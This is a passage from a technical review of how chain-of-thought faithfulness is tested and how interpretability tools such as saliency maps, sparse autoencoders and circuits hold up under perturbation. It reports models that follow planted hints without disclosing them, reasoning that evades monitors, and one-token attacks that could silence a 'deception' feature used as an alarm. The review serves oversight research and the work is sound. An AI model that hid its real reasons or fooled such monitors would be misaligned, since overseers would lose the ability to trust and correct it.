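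Aravindan and Kejriwal scored robustness by correct answers, dividing a model's accuracy with the edit by its accuracy without it. They tested 13 models on 100 school-level problems for each of five kinds of edit. Arithmetic errors reduced accuracy most, mainly in small models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and GPT-5.2 from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. Sonnet therefore gets a perfect robustness score, but on a test that counts changed answers, the same result would suggest that its written reasoning hardly affects its answers. This ambiguity affects any comparison of model sizes that relies on planted mistakes. Lanham and colleagues avoided it in their comparison by removing the reasoning altogether.

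Some responses fit none of the rows above. In a problem about squats, the researchers added a sentence saying that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B followed neither the original steps nor the false sum, but reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45. A test that counts changed answers would still classify this as dependence on the reasoning.

Changing the units also lowered accuracy by about nine points on average. Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that many of the questions don't say whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

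### Easy and hard tasks

To tell whether a model ignored an altered reasoning step or corrected it, someone has to read what the model wrote next. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, made the model continue and classified the continuations. Of 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, 45.3% ignored the altered step, 26.9% corrected it and 27.8% carried the error forward to a wrong answer.

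The share that carried the error forward depended heavily on the task:

| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MMLU (academic subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Because different tasks required different edits, Jia and Mu also made the same kind of edit on easy and hard problems. When they changed numbers, Gemma carried the error forward 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a set of multi-step sums. They conclude that written steps affect the answer more as a task approaches the limit of the model's ability. This agrees with the results on ARC Easy and AQuA. The reasoning model is an exception, perhaps because it learned during training to check its own work.

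Separating continuations that ignored the error from those that corrected it was much less reliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to do the sorting, and tried four versions of its instructions on the continuations that had not carried the error forward. The share sorted as "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the four versions. Two people who independently sorted 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so the distinction is real, but the automatic sorting cannot yet be trusted to make it.

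Llama-3.1-8B had quite different results on GSM8K in the two studies. It carried forward 12.4% of errors in Jia and Mu's study but lost 35 points of accuracy in Aravindan and Kejriwal's. Jia and Mu had the model continue its own reasoning, and only on questions it had already solved. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it the opening of a solution from the dataset. A model may rely more on a solution it is given than on a slip in its own working, so the rate at which it carries errors forward reflects the set-up as well as the model.

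### Edits that should not change the answer

If a test is meant to change a model's answer, the edit must give the model a reason to change it. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rated edits from 0, for those that leave the reasoning that leads to the answer intact, to 3, for those that clearly support a different option. In one of their examples, an edit calls bacon a vegetable, which changes the meaning a great deal but has no bearing on the answer.

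They had a language model rate an existing collection of edited chains of thought, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with a person's. In every dataset, more than half the edits were rated 0 or 1, and for most of the models that had written the reasoning, fewer than 10% were rated 3. Researchers who expected these edits to change answers would have judged the models unfaithful partly because the edits were weak. An edit's strength here means how much it affects the argument. Jia and Mu altered numbers by amounts ranging from adding one to more than doubling the original, and the rate of carried errors changed by at most four points.

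Le and colleagues compared edits of equal strength to the reasoning and to the question. With the strongest edits, Llama-3-8B changed its answer on a science test 29% of the time when the reasoning changed and 84% of the time when the question changed. Strong edits to the reasoning were rare, so the 29% is imprecise. It may also be reasonable for the model to respond less to edited reasoning, because a wrong step contradicts a question the model can still read, whereas an altered question has a different answer.

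People's judgments provide another check. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used a benchmark in which annotators had marked more than 1,300 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Part of it comes with a score for how much the answer depends on each step:

score = average over steps i of | P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i) |

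A high score was supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, but correct answers with reasoning that annotators called faithful had the lowest average, 0.23, and those with reasoning they called post-hoc had the highest, 0.41. Given one faithful and one unfaithful example, the score identified the unfaithful one only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing. As in the button problem, the model's competence then makes its reasoning look unfaithful.

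They also found that 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers. Jia and Mu tested only questions the model had answered correctly, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes that filter as standard practice. The usual tests may therefore leave out most of the reasoning people consider unfaithful. But the annotators' labels are also judgments, and people may be quicker to distrust reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

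### Resampling instead of editing

An artificial mistake puts the model in a situation it would rarely create for itself. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided this by letting small Qwen3 models continue from each point in their own reasoning, 50 times per point. The importance of a step is then

P(same final answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | reasoning before the step)

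In one geometry problem, a step that questioned whether the problem set-up contained an error had no effect. A later step that questioned the coordinates of a particular point raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look much alike, and when Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps, the models were only partly successful.

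When Du and colleagues turned on the smallest model's "thinking" mode, which makes it write much longer reasoning, the share of responses already likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this as problems being effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations still contained written reasoning, so the result shows only that no single step decided the outcome. The model may still have needed to write steps of some kind.

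### Hint tests

In a hint test, the tester knows one cause of the model's answer because they put it in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards particular answers, for example by arranging the worked examples in a pattern. Models often followed the bias but gave other reasons for their answers.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure that Chen and colleagues used in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and repeats it with some changes. The tester first asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint pointing to another option. Only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option count, and the result is

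disclosure rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches

Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size did not predict them well.

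Models acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer key obtained without authorisation. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

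That standard can change the result even when the transcripts are the same. Young's main judge, a language model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to other language models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. The transcripts evidently often mention the professor without indicating that the opinion determined the answer.

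The result also depends on whether the tester reads the reasoning or the final answer. A cruder count of words acknowledging the hint found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so people who saw only its final answers would learn nothing about the hint.

Reasoning models seem to disclose planted cues more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared them with seven ordinary models, which rarely mentioned the cues. But reasoning models do not yet disclose cues reliably. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that reasoning models denied seeing any hint while evidently using it.

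When a model changes its answer after being given a hint but doesn't mention the hint, that is fairly direct evidence that its reasoning left out a cause of the answer. It is not quite conclusive, because an unsure model might have switched for other reasons and would then have had no reason to mention the hint. Young asked each question only once without the hint, so he could not subtract the switches that would have happened anyway.

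### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Reasoning is unfaithful if the reasons it gives did not contribute to the answer, and incomplete if they did but others are left out. Some omission is unavoidable because a short text can't report everything that happens in a large network. Suppose a model picks option B partly because a professor recommended it and partly because a fact about magnets supports it. If the model writes only about magnets, its explanation is incomplete but not unfaithful.

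They first reproduced the usual result on three small models and three question sets. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking one option. The hint test flagged at least 80% of cases as unfaithful in every combination, and nearly all when the hint was the metadata or the squares.

They then applied two other measures to the flagged cases. The first replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of cases passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The second trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and used the same criterion. At least half of the testable cases passed for Llama-3.2-3B, while Gemma-3-4B did worse on this measure and better on the first.

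These measures test whether the text, or what it says, influences the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text discloses a particular influence. A chain of thought can influence the answer without disclosing the hint's influence, so the disagreement reflects two meanings of "faithful" and doesn't show that the hint test was wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava's next experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each question. If n of these switched to the hinted answer and c of those disclosed the hint, the chance of at least one disclosure among k randomly chosen switches is

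1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 draws, Gemma-3-4B came close to 90% for the professor's opinion. The other two models stayed below 50%, and for the metadata and the squares more draws barely helped any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor was incompleteness, because the models could mention the hint and simply did not do so every time.

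This conclusion is less secure than the figure suggests. If 16 of 128 responses disclose the hint, the formula gives about 90% for sixteen draws, but someone who reads a single response would still miss the hint seven times out of eight. The researchers also argue that the steady rise with k is evidence against chance disclosure, but the formula rises with k whenever c is above zero, whatever the reason for the disclosures. The difference between hints supports their view better, though very low disclosure rates for the metadata and the squares would also produce nearly flat curves.

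Errors by the judge they used to detect disclosure add further doubt. Compared with their own reading, only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. With sixteen draws, it has sixteen chances to report a disclosure that isn't there. The researchers got the same outcome when they reran the other two measures on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, but this check did not cover the repeated sampling.

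Their last experiment separated two ways a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question x and a chain of thought c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint.

direct effect = average of [ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]

indirect effect = average of [ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the unhinted question is paired with the reasoning that the hint produced. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was above zero in every combination of model and question set, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint therefore acted partly through the text. The reasoning could still be unfaithful, because a paragraph arguing for option B will make B more likely whether or not its arguments are the model's real reasons.

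Results for larger models were mixed. The flagged share fell as low as 65% on one set of questions. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, repeated sampling raised disclosure for all three hints, with the largest increase for the professor hint.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning matters most to someone who wants to know whether the stated reasons are real. It helps little in checking a decision for bias, because a loan officer who gives true reasons but omits the deciding one still misleads the applicant.

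### Text edits and activation patches

A model that follows an edited step may only be reading the altered text and continuing consistently with it. Activation patching can test whether the step also matters inside the network. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane published this comparison in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (September 2026).

They used lookup puzzles with invented names so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Suppose the prompt states that the dax of Blick is Grunkum, the pell of Grunkum is Tavo, and the pell of Sorvel is Wimbo, then asks for the pell of the dax of Blick. The model writes "Grunkum" as step 1 and "Tavo" as step 2. If the answer depends on step 1, replacing Grunkum with Sorvel in that step should change the answer to Wimbo specifically, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all.

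A text edit writes "Sorvel" in place of "Grunkum" and lets the model continue. A patch leaves the word "Grunkum" in the text but replaces the activations at that position, in one layer, with those from a run in which the model wrote "Sorvel". The puzzles took two to six steps. For Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, the answer changed to the predicted name in these shares of cases:

| Intervention | Answers that became the predicted one |
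|---|---|
| Text edit to the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch to the fact in the prompt (the ceiling) | 83% |
| Patch to the written step | 76.9% |
| The same patch at a random position | 11.3% |

Patches to the written step came close to the ceiling, so the model used most of its stated steps on these puzzles. Of the matched cases, 111 changed only under the text edit and 14 only under the patch. The gap between the two methods was about 20 points for two-step puzzles and under 7 for six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the internal computation depends on the written steps, especially on easy problems. In Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, patches succeeded 68.4% of the time with two steps and 29.7% with six.

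But the patches may also understate that dependence. Even patching the original fact in the prompt succeeded five points less often than the text edit, so part of the gap may reflect the limits of patching one layer. The patched model still had access to "Grunkum" in the text, and the researchers had to truncate activations when two names split into different numbers of tokens. In early layers, a patch nearly amounts to swapping the word itself, so they used a somewhat later layer for their main figure.

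The puzzles also suit the method unusually well, because each step is a single name and altering it has one predictable consequence. This is rarely true of a mathematical proof or a medical judgement. Both models belong to one family and are small by current standards. The 76.9% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate results for large models or ordinary questions, but the comparison shows that text edits and patches can disagree on the same items.

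### Reasoning that never appears in the text

Both kinds of test examine written reasoning, and current models can do more without it than earlier models could. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rows of dots did not help their model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent frontier models benefit from meaningless filler, which gives them room for more computation before they answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it does not reveal what the model computed. Models that reason in vectors, such as CODI, write no readable intermediate steps.

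According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Monitorability here means how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI added that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. In November, Wang and colleagues found in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

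The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). It reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

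These findings change what the tests measure, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning will give the same answer after almost any edit to the text. This happened on ARC Easy in 2023, and the range of such problems is growing. One response is to rely on written reasoning only for tasks the model can't do without it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested that idea on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring could fail even when the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. Reasoning that the model needs can still omit what a monitor is looking for.

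### What each test can support

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An edited step leads to exactly the answer it implies | The model can read that step and compute from it | Whether the unedited step had the same influence |
| The answer survives an edit | Little, until someone reads whether the model ignored or corrected the edit | Whether the edit was strong enough to matter |
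| The model adopts a hint without mentioning it | The reasoning left out a probable cause of the answer | Whether the reasons it did give also played a part |
| The model mentions the hint it adopted | The model can report this kind of influence | Whether it reports influences that nobody planted |
| A patch at a written step produces the predicted answer | The network's internal representation of that step feeds into the answer | Whether this holds where no answer can be predicted in advance |

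To test whether a particular step matters, a tester should therefore combine a strong edit with a patch, and read the continuation as well as the answer. To test for a suspected hidden influence, such as a preference for the user's opinion, the tester should plant that influence and compare how often the answer switches with how often it switches across repeated runs without the hint.

Hint tests would lose much of their value if developers trained models to pass them. Zaman and Srivastava point to a training method that encourages models to say when they exploit a flaw in how their answers are scored, and warn that its test cases closely resembled its training cases. A model could learn to mention hints involving professors and answer keys without revealing its other reasons. A tester would have to keep some kinds of hint out of training to find out whether the model also mentions hints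 it wasn't trained to disclose.

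## Whether interpretability tools survive perturbation

Much of the evidence about a model's internal computation comes from tools such as gradient-based saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. These tools work on the same input as the model, so a perturbation can change their results too. A tool can fail by showing a change when the model's computation has stayed the same, or by missing a change that did occur.

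### Attacks on saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most for a classifier's output. The simplest kind scores each pixel by the size of its gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked this map and two refinements of it. Their search solves

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label

where I is the map and D measures how much two maps differ. They tested SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely moved, but the maps changed drastically. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

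Random perturbations of the same size left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. They hardly altered the overall shape of the maps, however, so this count exaggerates the change a viewer would notice. The searched perturbations altered the maps far more.

A classifier with two pixels shows how easily a saliency map can change. Its score is the larger of the two brightness values, which are 0.51 and 0.50. Only the first pixel affects the score, so the map marks that pixel alone. If we darken the first pixel by 0.01 and brighten the second by 0.01, the score is still 0.51, but the map now marks only the second pixel. Both maps are right, because the classifier responds to a different pixel after the change.

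Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way, attributing them to the network, whose gradient changes quickly from one input to the next. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and they write that it "correctly captures" the sensitivity before and after the attack. In a linear classifier, such as the one with 10,000 weights described earlier, the gradient is the same at every input. An attacker can flip its label with faint speckle but can't alter its gradient map, so a stable map does not imply a stable prediction.

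### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

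Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the test because their maps changed when the network's layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient travels back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. A viewer who sees a neatly outlined bird may therefore conclude that the network found the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

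Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a less clear result. The bird in the image stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signed values lost all correlation with the original ones almost at once.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. The results of the randomisation test depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method may therefore fail because a single object dominates the test photographs, so that any reasonable map would mark the same place. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

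*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) also reports that explanations for text classifiers become slightly less stable under paraphrase, even when the predicted label stays the same.

### One-token attacks on sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers now rely more on the features that sparse autoencoders find. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, define robustness for these features by a correspondence with meaning. Texts with similar meanings should activate similar features, and texts with unrelated meanings should activate different ones. Since nobody can measure distance in meaning directly, they count changed tokens instead. For a text x₁ with features z₁, the attacker looks for

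the x₁′ that maximises d(z₁, z₁′), with at most one token changed

or, in the targeted version, for the x₁′ whose features come closest to those of an unrelated text x₂. Attacks on the whole set of features measure overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. Attacks on a single feature succeed if they switch it on or off.

Li and colleagues tested the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using published autoencoders. They took 200 pairs of texts from each of four collections: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about art and science. They used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then tested them. They attacked each position separately, plus one token added at the end, and averaged the results.

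| Attack | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, all features | Make the active features differ from the original's | Overlap with the original fell to roughly 20–30% |
| Targeted, all features | Imitate the features of an unrelated text | Overlap with that text nearly doubled |
| Untargeted, one feature | Switch off a strong feature or switch on a very weak one | Switching off mostly worked; switching on consistently failed |
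| Targeted, one feature | Switch a feature to its state in the unrelated text | Worked for most features |

Perturbations could change over 60% of the selected single features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. The features that could not be switched on were probably "dead", meaning no input activates them. In one example, replacing "Depot" in a headline about Office Depot with a programming term left an overlap of 23.8%.

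To test whether the attacks had affected the language model itself, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect one broad property per collection, such as whether a request was harmful. On the attacked texts, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several cases no more often. The researchers also had the models summarise the texts, and the summaries rarely reflected the inserted token. They concluded that the attacks mainly affected how the autoencoder interpreted the activations.

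That conclusion is stronger than the checks support. A probe for harmfulness can keep working while hundreds of other features really change, and an odd token in a short headline gives the model something new to represent. Counting tokens is also a poor measure of meaning. One attack changed "sales decline" to "defenses decline", a change of subject that the features should reflect.

Their synonym test, which uses ordinary rewording, is less open to this objection. A language model replaced one word in each text with a synonym. Overlap between the feature sets fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the individual features the researchers were tracking switched on or off.

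### Tool error or genuine shift

A tool's reading may change under perturbation because the tool misreported a stable computation, or because the computation shifted and the tool reported the shift correctly. Comparing the two readings can't distinguish these cases, because both come from the tool. A tester needs a measurement that bypasses it. The most direct one is activation patching, in which the tester inserts the altered run's activations into the original run at the point where the tool reads them. If the output stays the same, the two sets of activations were equivalent for the later layers and the difference in the reading was tool error, at least for that task. If the output changes as expected from the reading, the shift was real.

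Patching requires the two texts to line up token by token, which rules out most natural paraphrases. Chan and colleagues therefore limited their patching to substituted and shuffled tokens. As a result, the evidence on sparse autoencoders comes mainly from less direct measurements, such as a feature's score before the step that determines whether it counts as active.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this score in autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. In one case, with k = 128, a rare feature ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase it ranked 155th and was dropped. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction of activations but lowered the chance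 that a rare feature survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. All of these autoencoders were applied to GPT-2, so that drop comes from the tool.

They then trained autoencoders so that a text's features would still rank above their competitors in a paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, survival of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%. Much of this gain may only reflect that features had become more likely to stay active regardless of what the second text was about. In a related measure over active features, retention under the true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but retention under a mismatched paraphrase rose almost as much, so the gap between them grew only from 0.238 to 0.248. The method helped a little on Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

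Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a mixture of causes for the loss of autoencoder features when a phrase changes. They compared the features active on the noun in phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's features. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the network, so the model had computed them but the autoencoder at the later layer no longer showed them. Of these, around 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The rest of the losses fitted no simple pattern. Bolik and colleagues doubt that superposition, which causes interference between overlapping features, explains losses on this scale.

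### Circuits that differ and compute the same thing

The best demonstration of tool error concerns circuits, the sets of connections behind particular behaviours. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to answer D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They ran a standard circuit-finding program on five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

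The models used largely the same mechanisms for rare and common tokens, although the circuits looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only for one group of tokens also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups confirmed that the activations were interchangeable. Comparing the circuit diagrams alone would have wrongly suggested separate mechanisms.

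Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. By disabling components, they confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two tasks, and the same tests detected this difference. Without this control, the negative result might only have meant that the tests were too weak, just as an attack can fail because it is too weak.

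Other results point to real variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small for each input, without the approximations that circuit-finding programs normally use. The effects still varied widely between similar inputs, and the approximations added noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that an improved method finds more consistent circuits when the examples are resampled, but that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. The copying experiment is a reason to ask for a swap test before accepting the claim about templates.

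Some findings hold up well when the prompt changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a circuit for completing sentences with the right name. When the sentences used different places and objects, the main attention heads contributed almost exactly as much as before, though the effects of deleting single autoencoder features varied more. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that features in attribution graphs kept consistent activation patterns across five phrasings of the same question, with stability above 0.90.

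### Random baselines for today's tools

The sanity checks of 2018 have modern counterparts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights instead of learned ones. In many settings, the features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

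Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random ones, and trained the rest. Fully trained autoencoders did hardly better than these baselines:

| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
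| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. With feature frequencies as uneven as those in real models, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed the activations well but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, which keeps the k highest scores, recovered 43%.

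Stability across training runs is a more reliable test than an interpretability score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on a random model scored well on interpretability, but their features did not reappear when training began from a different random start. Even on a trained GPT-2, some features failed to reappear however long the autoencoders were trained.

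Deleting a feature tests whether the model uses it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that respond to a single vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 combinations tested, but the effect depended on the autoencoder family. With the LlamaScope family, the item almost always returned close to its former rank, so the rest of the model evidently compensated for the loss.

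### Citing an interpretability result as evidence

Suppose a developer states that a model's "deception" feature stayed inactive during an audit. Someone relying on that statement needs to know how the feature behaved under perturbations that should have left it unchanged and under those that should have changed it.

| Test | What should happen | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the inputs | Reading stays the same | The result does not depend on the wording tried |
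| Search for the worst one-token change | Reading stays the same | The result withstood that search |
| Use new examples and retrain the tool from another random start | Reading stays the same | The result is not an accident of one run |
| Change the property that the feature is named for | Reading changes | The feature tracks that property on these inputs |
| Randomise the model's weights | Reading changes | The result depends on what the model learned |
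| Delete or swap the activations in question | Output changes as predicted | The model uses them on these inputs |

A tool that always returns the same map would pass the first three tests, and one that reacts to every stray token would pass the next two, so neither group is enough alone. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes beyond sampling and guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the example set. This guarantee covers only stability, so an unhelpful circuit could also have it.

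How much the cause of an instability matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A researcher studying the model needs to separate tool error from genuine shift. An overseer who uses the "deception" feature as an alarm does not, because the alarm fails in either case if an attacker can silence it with one token. The linear probes in Li and colleagues' experiments kept detecting harmful requests, but the attacks were not aimed at the probes. Testing whether they make a safer alarm would require an adaptive attack on them.

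Most of these measurements come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. A developer who cites a feature in a much larger model would have to run the tests on that model and on the autoencoder that produced the feature.
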